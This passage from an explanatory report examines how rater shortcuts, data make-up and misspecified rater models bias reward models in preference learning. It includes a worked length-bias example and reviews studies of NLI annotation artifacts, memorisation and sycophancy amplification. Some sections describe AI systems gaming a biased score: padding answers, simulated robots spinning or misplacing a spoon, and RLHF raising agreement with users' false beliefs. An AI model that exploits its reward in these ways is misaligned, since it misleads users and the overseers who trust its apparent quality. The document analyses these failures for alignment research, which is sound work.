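| Worse and shorter | 7% | −2.59 |

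The log-odds of a chance p, ln(p / (1 − p)), is the lead in score that gives that chance under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the score is a weighted sum of quality and length, the two weights must add up to 2.59 to match the first row, and the quality weight must be 0.53 larger than the length weight to match the second. The only solution is about 1.56 for quality and 1.03 for length, which also fits the other two rows.

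Nobody in this example wants long answers for their own sake, and the hurried raters just want to finish, but the reward model adds a point for every unit of length, about two-thirds of what it adds for a unit of quality. Training arrives at this weight because it improves the fit. A score based on quality alone would give the better answer a 78% chance of being preferred in every pair, and the average penalty would be 0.53 instead of 0.46. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the weight on length, because the table already shows what an unlimited number of them would look like.

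### Why an accuracy test misses the length weight

A common way to test a reward model is to count how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, using pairs left out of training. In the example, quality has a larger weight than length, so the model scores the better answer higher in all four kinds of pair. It would always agree with experts who marked the better answers. It would agree with the raters' own labels 78% of the time, but so would a model with no length weight, because both models pick the same winner in every pair and accuracy ignores the size of the score difference. The rule would have to decide more than 44% of judgements before the model scored a longer, worse answer above a shorter, better one.

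The length weight starts to matter when an AI system writes answers unlike those in the training pairs. If the same weights hold for those answers, two extra units of length add 2.06 points, more than the 1.56 points an answer loses by being one unit lower in quality. A system trained to raise its score can therefore pad its answers, which is usually easier than improving them.

The reward model would then be wrong even about the raters. It predicts they would choose the padded answer 62% of the time. But the hurried raters care only about which answer is longer, not by how much, so the padded answer would still win just 37% of the time. A real reward model is more complicated than a straight line, and its score for length might level off, but pairs with a gap of one unit can't show how it would score a gap of two.

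Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a severe failure of this kind in simulated robots. A computer generated the preferences from a known reward, so human shortcuts played no part. In a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, a reward model trained on about 52,000 comparisons picked the preferred movement in 96.6% of test pairs. But the arm trained on its score folded up and spun, and succeeded only 10% of the time, against 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The reward model scored the spinning arm far higher than the successful one. In a task about scratching an itch, the reward model's accuracy was 92.8% and the robot's success rate was 1%. Language models may fail differently, but these results show that a reward model can be accurate on familiar pairs and still produce a score that is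 useless to optimise.

### When the cue and quality go together

In the example, the fit could separate the effects of quality and length because the two were independent. Suppose instead that every rater is careful and the better answer is always the longer one. That answer wins 90% of the time, so the two weights must add up to 2.20, and the data don't constrain them further. The fit is perfect whether the whole 2.20 goes on quality or on length.

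The result then depends on the training method. Many methods penalise large weights, and one of these would divide the total evenly, giving length a weight of 1.10. That is slightly more than its weight with the hurried raters, even though no rater took a shortcut this time.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the same ambiguity with a video game called CoinRun. The player has to collect a coin, but the coin is always on the right, so an AI system can learn to run to the right instead. In another task that Tien and colleagues studied, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the person's head brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot moved the spoon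 behind the person's head.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state the condition that would rule this out, which they call latent positivity. Every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features are perfectly correlated, no amount of data will separate their effects. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, their effects can be separated, but only with much more data. For example, if the better answer is longer in 95% of pairs, only five comparisons in a hundred show what raters do when length and quality conflict.

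### Opposed rules and shared rules

The length weight disappears if length and quality are again independent and the hurried raters split evenly, with half always picking the longer answer and half always picking the shorter. The better answer then wins 78% of the time whether it is long or short.

| How raters make the 30% of hurried judgements | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| There are none, and all raters are careful | 2.20 | 0 |
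| All pick the longer answer | 1.56 | 1.03 |
| Half pick the longer, half the shorter | 1.27 | 0 |
| All flip a coin | 1.27 | 0 |

Opposed rules dilute the signal by making labels less predictable and shrinking the quality weight, but the score still ranks answers correctly, and developers can partly make up for its smaller size by optimising harder. When raters share a rule, the signal is biased, and optimising harder makes that worse. Hiring more raters doesn't remove the bias if the new ones follow the same rule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements correlate at 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, while the average bias stays the same.

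The last two rows of the table are identical, so pooled comparisons can't show whether raters followed opposite rules or no rule at all. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a general result like this by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the hidden types of rater when raters differ. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI collected such rankings for InstructGPT but split them into pairs to fit the reward model.

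Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity or tiredness. They prove that hidden context leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, on average, if it adds the same kind of random error to every answer independently. Choosing by coin flip is harmless in much the same way. Opposed length rules don't meet this condition, because a rater who likes long answers overrates every long answer. The two rules cancel exactly in the example but may not elsewhere.

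When raters' rules are opposed rather than shared, training can produce a new preference if there is a middle option. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two raters of coffee, one who liked it iced and one who liked it hot. A model trained on their pooled choices learned to serve it lukewarm, which neither wanted. The researchers then simulated one rater who favoured short sentences and another who favoured long ones. The language model trained on their choices wrote many more medium-length sentences than either rater would have.

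Something similar happens with real labels. In HH-RLHF, raters followed instructions to judge some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. These raters weren't taking shortcuts, but the reward model wasn't given the standard behind each label.

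### When the assumed rater is wrong

When people don't choose in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, statisticians call the model misspecified. A misspecified model can still fit the data well, so the fit may not reveal the error. In the example, the weights reproduce all four percentages exactly.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that this is not a quirk of the numbers. In Xing's model, raters have limited attention and fall back on defaults:

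log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

Value here means what the rater would conclude after considering everything relevant. Suppose the rater pays the same attention to every pair, and the default comes from a consistent liking for some feature, such as a familiar format or a concise answer. Xing proves that the Bradley-Terry fit then adds this liking to the score without any misfit.

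At least two explanations would therefore produce the example's table. Perhaps 30% of judgements follow a length rule, or perhaps every rater sincerely gives quality a weight of 1.56 and length a weight of 1.03. Pairs with a two-unit gap in length could distinguish these two explanations, but a sincere taste for length that levels off would also fit the new pairs. Xing proves that, in general, choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result about behaviour as a whole.

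If the developers somehow knew about the rule, they could correct for it. They would subtract the 30% of choices that the rule gave to the longer answer and divide the rest by 0.7, which gives 90% for the better answer whether it is long or short. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot inferred what people wanted from their actions. Wrongly assuming that people were rational apart from random error did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one case, a shortsighted person headed for a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away to notice. The robot assumed the person had chosen between the two rewards, so it overestimated the value of the small one. Similarly, if raters pick longer answers because they are in a hurry, a reward model can treat those choices as a preference for detail.

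Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof relies on a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition that rules out such cases, they prove that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. The condition roughly means that an action which becomes less attractive as some reward increases doesn't become attractive again as that reward increases further. They studied demonstrations, in which people act and a program infers their goals, so the results don't carry over directly to pairwise choices. But the results do suggest that a better model of raters would usually be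 worth having, even if it were imperfect.

Uneven attention can make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when raters share no rule. In an example from Xing, A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but the other differences are not. With one choice of numbers, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. Most raters prefer the better answer in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry fit gives B a higher score than A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when all pairs are equally common, the fit ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. B ranks first because its average win rate is 64%, while A's is 60%.

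Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 AI models. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no single score can represent that. The circular part made up 4.2% of the pattern in the votes, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is small, and Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters could also produce it. The test would miss a shared length rule like the one in the worked example, because a single score represents that rule perfectly.

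### How optimisation amplifies the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a score makes an unwanted feature more common. They were interested in agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to length as well. Let g be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, let r be its score, and let β be the strength of the optimisation. For an ideal system that balances a high score against staying close to its starting point,

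change in the share of answers with the feature = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over the answers the system gave before this training. The feature becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that answers with the feature have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers without it. This quantity gives extra weight to the highest scores. When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores:

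E[r | g = 1] > E[r | g = 0]

Shapira and colleagues trace this gap back to the raters. Take all pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't, and let P be the chance that raters choose the one with the feature. The bias is the average log-odds:

B = E[ln(P / (1 − P))]

If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, B equals the gap in average score. In the worked example, the longer answer is better in half the pairs, where the log-odds of raters choosing it are 2.59, and worse in the other half, where they are −0.53. The average is 1.03, which is again the length weight. With opposed rules, the log-odds in the two halves are 1.27 and −1.27, so B is zero.

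Suppose that half of a system's answers are long and, independently, half are good, with a gap of one unit in each case. With β at 1, training raises the share of long answers to 74% and the share of good ones to 83%. With β at 2, the shares are 89% and 96%. Because the answers get better, a developer who checks only quality will see a success. Even a slight bias can grow a great deal. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if bias moves raters from a 50% to a 53% preference for one answer, its score rises by about 0.12 relative to the other. If β is 10, a system that was equally likely to give either answer will now give the favoured one 77% of the time.

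The condition also depends on what the system initially writes. If its long answers are always its worse ones, B is −0.53 and weak optimisation makes answers shorter, even though the weight on length is positive. B can be negative even when raters prefer the feature most of the time. If nine in ten flattering answers each beat a plain one 60% of the time, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time, raters choose flattery in 54% of these pairs. But B is slightly negative because the rare defeats are so lopsided.

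Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the AI system's reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had another system write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

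So the gap in scores predicted the direction of the change, although the theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. The size of the gap is less certain because the agreeing and factual answers came from different instructions, and the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone.

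## What happened when earlier models were trained on shortcut-taking annotators' work?

Before reward models were common, researchers were already studying whether models pick up the habits of the workers who produce their training data. These models were language classifiers, which sort texts into categories or pick the right answer to a question. Crowd workers supplied the training data, often by writing the sentences or questions themselves. Most of these classifiers are now obsolete, but the studies are among the few that examined both the workers' habits and the resulting models.

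### Guessing the answer from half the question

One popular task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. To build a data set called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. A classifier was given a caption and a new sentence, and had to predict which of the three labels applied.

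In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the new sentence, without the caption, and it chose the right label 67% of the time. Because the label describes how the sentence relates to the caption, the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later data set with more varied texts, their classifier scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

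A sentence's wording and length were both clues to its label. To write a false sentence, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For a true sentence they replaced "dog" with "animal", and for a possible one they added a detail such as "tall" or "sad". Half of the possible sentences had at least nine words, while 60% of the true ones had seven or fewer.

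Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted these habits to write quickly. They also point out that the example in the guidelines contains "animals" and "outdoors" and adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", so some workers may have copied it. The data don't record how much effort the workers made.

Such clues can also arise without tired or hurried people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI workers' instructions to the language models GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. A classifier that saw only the new sentences scored 86 to 96% on the data these models wrote, compared with 72% on the human data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 sentences. Some of Llama's giveaway words, including "catch", came from the example in the instructions.

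A classifier that can also see the caption might not rely on the clues in the data. Gururangan and colleagues called a test item easy if their sentence-only classifier got it right, and hard if it didn't. Three leading classifiers that also read the caption scored 92 to 93% on the easy SNLI items and 69 to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that these classifiers relied heavily on the clues. But a classifier that used only the same clues as the sentence-only one would have got the hard items wrong, so the leading classifiers must have made considerable use of the captions too.

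Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use context by rewriting it. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" is false if the caption puts her in a lush green field, and true if the caption puts her in the Sahara. They took 600 items that were easy for simple classifiers, from SNLI and a related data set, and edited them so that the right label changed. A classifier trained on the original data got more than 70% right in every group except SNLI sentences that went from possibly true to definitely true, where it got 42%.

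The answer also depends on the data set. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced one of a classifier's two input texts with a random one, which should make an attentive classifier change its answer. Classifiers trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47 to 82% of the time. Those trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, did so more than 97% of the time, although the questions alone gave strong clues to the answers. Adding examples with swapped texts to the MultiNLI training data raised one model's rate from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of accuracy.

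Other researchers collected harder data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that classifiers that see only the new sentence did poorly on the data set of the same name. Researchers were still working on the clues in SNLI in 2026, when *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) described a training method that cut a model's agreement with a clue-based classifier from about 50% to 45%.

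### Habits that belong to one writer

Many SNLI workers used the same give-away words. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked instead for individual workers' habits. A few people often write most of a data set, and one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a collection of science questions. If such a person has a habit that correlates with the right answer, a classifier can learn the habit instead of the science.

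Including the writer's identity in a classifier's input for each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. Accuracy also rose by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance. Classifiers could also identify some of the most prolific writers from the text alone.

Geva and colleagues then tested classifiers on examples from writers who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five occasional writers. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on these groups' questions than on random sets of the same size. Each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy was lower for all five. On the other two data sets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

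Geva and colleagues tested whether models do worse on new writers' questions just because those questions are harder. They moved 10 to 30% of a prolific writer's questions from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, more than would be expected if the questions were simply hard. It hardly changed on MultiNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few people.

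These results show that a model can learn one person's habits, but those habits could be a favourite topic or turn of phrase rather than a shortcut. Reward models may also be less prone to learning personal habits. When OpenAI tested InstructGPT's reward models on raters left out of training, accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

### Measuring habits, questions and models together

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, traced the effects of annotators' working habits through to model performance. Seventy-three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read short Wikipedia passages and wrote 1,225 four-option multiple-choice questions. The instructions asked for hard questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone. Software recorded the workers' keystrokes and the time they spent.

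From these records and the finished questions, the researchers calculated six behavioural traces for each worker:

- little time spent
- little effort, judged from the amount of writing and typing
- putting the correct answer first among the options
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same words from question to question
- copying text from the passage

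They also calculated a combined measure that captured several traces at once.

To find out whether the traces were related to how people think, the researchers used cognitive reflection tests, which contain problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp, the lamp costs $25, not the $50 that first comes to mind. Of the 59 workers who had written at least five questions, 49 took the tests. Their scores correlated moderately with the traces, and most strongly with the combined measure.

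These correlations probably overstate how well the traces measure shortcut-taking. The researchers calculated several versions of some traces, such as four measures of time, and kept whichever correlated best with the test scores. Those scores also depend partly on ability. Someone who finds the task difficult may write simple questions while trying hard, and the correlations don't separate that person from someone who is saving effort.

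About 68% of the workers were in the top quarter of users for at least one trace, and 14% were for at least four. If the six traces were unrelated, we would expect about 82% and 4%. So the traces tend to occur in the same people, though partly because a short question takes less time to write. We can't tell from these figures how many people took shortcuts, because some workers would be in the top quarter even if everyone worked carefully.

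Malaviya and colleagues next tried the questions on limited models. One was given no passage, another no question, and a third only the first and last sentences of the passage. A fourth mostly matched words. One of the researchers also answered questions after skimming each passage for 30 seconds, and got 80% right. Questions by the heaviest shortcut-takers were easier for the models and the researcher, taken together. The link was weak for time and effort, and stronger for some of the other traces. The researchers also read the questions and found that those by heavy shortcut-takers were less often valid and more often needed only word matching.

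Finally, the researchers trained models on questions written by the third of workers who used shortcuts most, and tested them on questions written by the other workers. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of questions written by randomly chosen workers.

| Trace used to pick the heaviest third | Accuracy when trained on the heaviest third | Accuracy when trained on random workers |
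|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Little effort | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Correct answer first | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Answer from first or last sentence | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Reused words | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Copying | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Combined measure | 83.4% | 86.9% |

The combined measure gives a gap of 3.5 points, but two of the six traces show little or no gap. Each test used roughly 800 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone. The researchers also made only three random splits for each comparison.

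The test questions are a bigger problem. A model trained on the heaviest shortcut-takers' work was tested only on questions by more careful workers, while the comparison model's test set included some shortcut-takers' questions. Malaviya and colleagues had already found that shortcut-takers' questions were easier for limited models. If they were also easier for ordinary models, the comparison model would score higher even if both had learned equally well. A fairer experiment would train one model on heavy shortcut-takers' work and another on careful workers' work, then test both on the same new questions.

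The results also give little support to Geva's finding about unfamiliar writers. Malaviya and colleagues trained more models on questions drawn at random from the whole pool, so the same person's questions could appear in both training and testing. These models averaged 87.5% across the seven comparisons, the same as the models trained on randomly chosen workers' questions and tested on other people's.

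Workers did not use heuristics more as they went on. For the five traces of heuristic use that the researchers could examine this way, the average correlation with a question's position in the worker's sequence was between −0.09 and 0.02. Longer passages, and passages with fewer named people and places, made no significant difference either. This suggests that workers brought their habits with them. But the researchers asked people to write no more than 32 questions, or about two hours' work, so the result provides little evidence about rules that might develop over weeks.

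### Five layouts of one task

The small order effects in hate-speech labels described earlier came from data collected for *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), a study of task layout. The researchers randomly assigned raters to one of five layouts, and each group labelled the same 3,000 tweets. They trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each layout and tested them on labels pooled from all five. The accuracy figures below give equal weight to tweets with and without the label, so guessing would score 50%.

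| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Accuracy, offensive | Accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
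| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The one-screen layout needed the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Raters may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied, which would be satisficing, or seeing the two categories side by side may have made them distinguish more sharply between hateful and merely offensive content. Kern and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

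The differences in accuracy are only 2 or 3 points, and no layout was best for both labels. The best evidence that differences between raters' labels carried over to the models is in the predictions about offensive language. The one-screen labels disagreed most with those from other layouts, and the models trained on them disagreed most with the other models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their predictions agreed with the other models' at 0.68 to 0.75, while the other four sets of predictions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. There was no such clear pattern for hate speech.

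Kern and colleagues found that models had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on, as they should have if each had learned habits specific to its layout. Each layout had a different group of raters, which may explain some of the differences between models.

AI labellers are sensitive to layout as well. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 designs. In the six designs most comparable with the human ones, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much as among people, and the share labelled hate speech 1.9 times as much. When asked for both labels together, people called fewer tweets offensive, but the language models called more of them offensive. Layout can therefore shift labels even when the labeller isn't bored or in a hurry. Reiter and colleagues did not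 train classifiers on these labels, so the effect on later models is unknown.

### From classifiers to reward models

Writing a sentence on request is different from choosing between two answers. A worker who writes "Nobody is outside" when asked for a false sentence has usually produced a correct example. The habit makes "nobody" correlate with falsehood in the data, much as length can correlate with quality even when every rater is careful. Ines's shortcut, by contrast, can put the wrong label on a pair. The work of Kern's raters was closer to hers, since they judged texts that other people had written, but they judged tweets one at a time instead of choosing between two.

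Mistakes also have different consequences in classifiers and reward models. A classifier that associates "nobody" with falsehood will mislabel some true sentences, but developers don't optimise an AI system against it the way they do against a reward model. A cue that lowers a classifier's accuracy by 2 or 3 points could therefore do much more damage in a reward model, or very little if the AI system never learns to exploit it.

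Reward models can also fail to reflect uncertainty in the labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that when raters disagree about which of two answers is better, reward models tend to favour one about as strongly as when raters agree, even when trained on every rater's label.

Larger models may, however, be less affected by annotators' shortcuts. Parmar and colleagues, who traced patterns in crowd workers' questions to the examples in their instructions, also trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern. On the six data sets where they tested two sizes of the language model T5, the smaller one scored about 9 points lower on questions that broke the pattern, and the larger one about 4 points lower. With the full training data, the gaps were about 5 points and 1 point. The larger T5 had 770 million parameters, while the reward model described in the Nemotron-Cascade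 report started from a language model nearly a hundred times that size. Such a model may depend less on patterns in its training data, but the T5 results don't show whether it would also avoid learning a preference that many raters share.

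## Do reward models contain these shortcuts, and did raters put them there?

Researchers have documented many times that reward models score answers partly by length, formatting and tone. Determining where these shortcuts come from is much harder.

### Length in earlier reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to questions. In Stack, votes by visitors to technical question-and-answer sites decided which answer was better. In RLCD, a language model wrote the answers under different instructions, such as a request to be unhelpful, and the labels came from those instructions, without anyone comparing the answers.

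The researchers then generated eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between the answers' scores and their lengths, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect straight line.

| Data set | Preferred answer was the longer one | Score-length correlation | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy before and after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
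| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the scores followed length closely. This is possible because a correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length, not how many points extra length adds. The WebGPT model had learned little that predicted people's choices, so even a weak preference for length could account for most of the variation.

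Training an AI system on these scores made its answers longer. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find out how much of the higher score came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. Only 2% of the score gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original system's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained on the real reward model. A preference for length among the judges does not seem to explain this result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original system, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, although it was even longer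 than the answers trained on the length formula.

To test whether the labels caused the correlation between length and reward, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost at every difference in length. This removed the correlation on Stack and WebGPT. The Stack model still predicted choices fairly well, but the WebGPT model lost nearly everything else it had learned. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. A correlation can't show whether a model rewards length itself, because the model may reward detail, which takes more words.

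Balancing can also remove a preference that raters really have. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes later work in which balancing more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

### Guessing by the cue, memorising the exceptions

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined what reward models do with pairs they have never seen. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment, and worked in four steps:

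1. They drew 25 overlapping subsets of each data set and trained a reward model on each subset, always starting from the same language model with 1 billion parameters. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five. One person's choices always went in or out together, so a model could not learn that person's taste from their other pairs.
2. For each pair, they took the probability that each model gave to the answer the person had chosen. They averaged it over the 20 models that had trained on the pair, and separately over the five that had not.
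3. They subtracted the second average from the first. The difference measures how much a model's success on a pair depends on having trained on that pair, which they call counterfactual memorisation.
4. They described each answer by 84 features, such as length, emotional tone and whether it complied with the request. They added facts about the person and the AI model that wrote the answer. A small neural network then predicted the two averages and their difference from these features, and a standard method called SHAP divided each prediction among the features.

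Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater chose a one-line answer over a long one. Models trained on this pair give the one-line answer an 85% chance of being chosen, and models not trained on it give 30%. The 55-point difference means that the first group gets the pair right mainly because it memorised it. If the rater had chosen the long answer, the figures for that answer might be 95% and 80%, because other pairs would already have taught both groups to predict that choice.

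The table shows how much each group of features contributed, on average, to predictions about pairs in the training data ("seen") and pairs outside it ("unseen").

| Features | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community, seen | Community, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model that wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the person's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
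| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Facts about the person | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Length and complexity affected the models' performance at least twice as much on unseen pairs as on seen ones. The models did better on an unseen pair when the person had chosen the longer or more complex answer, and had to memorise many of the pairs in which the person had chosen the simpler one. They also predicted that people would choose answers that did what the user asked, and learned the pairs in which people preferred a refusal mostly by memorising them.

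A separate analysis of PRISM, in which a program found the features, gave similar results. The chosen answers were long, neutral and fully compliant in the pairs that models predicted well either way, but brief, sometimes a single word, in the pairs that needed the most memorising.

Length was one default, but in PRISM it mattered less than which of 21 AI models had written the answer. The reward models ranked those 21 much as people did, so a familiar style could stand in for quality. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people came from a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result.

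Agreement with the user contributed little. When only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, models did much worse on unseen pairs, so they had not learned a general rule favouring such answers.

This is good evidence that reward models fall back on simple cues, but it doesn't show that raters did. Reward models would have learned the same defaults from careful raters who usually preferred the more detailed answer.

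The experiment also has technical limits. Each "unseen" average comes from only five models. The features explained about half of the variation in those averages for PRISM and less than two-fifths for Community Alignment, but this doesn't show that they caused it. Verhoeven and colleagues trained their models on the data three times, although accuracy on new pairs was best after one pass, so the models probably memorised more than usual. They repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer subsets, and the results agreed closely, but many reward models are much larger.

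### When the bias points the other way

Some newer reward models have the opposite length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a public ranking. On school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, one of about 170 words and one that a language model had padded to about 480. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often at either length.

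None of the five did. An older model could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when both were of normal length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

The preference for confidence was more uniform across models. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the plain one to one that began by expressing doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed doubt.

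The reversal for length shows that developers can change the direction of a bias by choosing different training pairs, even if nothing about the human raters changes.

### Three possible sources

A reward model's bias can come from the raters' choices, the make-up of the data set, or the learner, meaning the language model it started from and the way developers trained it. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

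| Source | Example | What should change the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | Hurried raters pick the longer answer | Careful raters labelling the same pairs |
| Make-up of the data | Better AI models also write longer answers | Different pairs for the same raters |
| The learner | Training favours features that are easy to detect | A different starting model or training method, with the same labels |

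These sources can also combine. For example, when length and quality nearly always go together in the data, the learning algorithm determines how much weight each gets.

### Do the labels predict the bias?

If a model learns its biases from labels, its preferences should follow the patterns in its training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) provide figures to check this in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed one feature at a time from AI answers and had preference models choose between the versions with and without it, using 200 pairs per feature. The table covers one reward model, FsfairX, and its training data, 700,000 comparisons pooled from many public data sets.

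| Feature | Share of preferred answers with it | Share of rejected answers with it | How often the model chose the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

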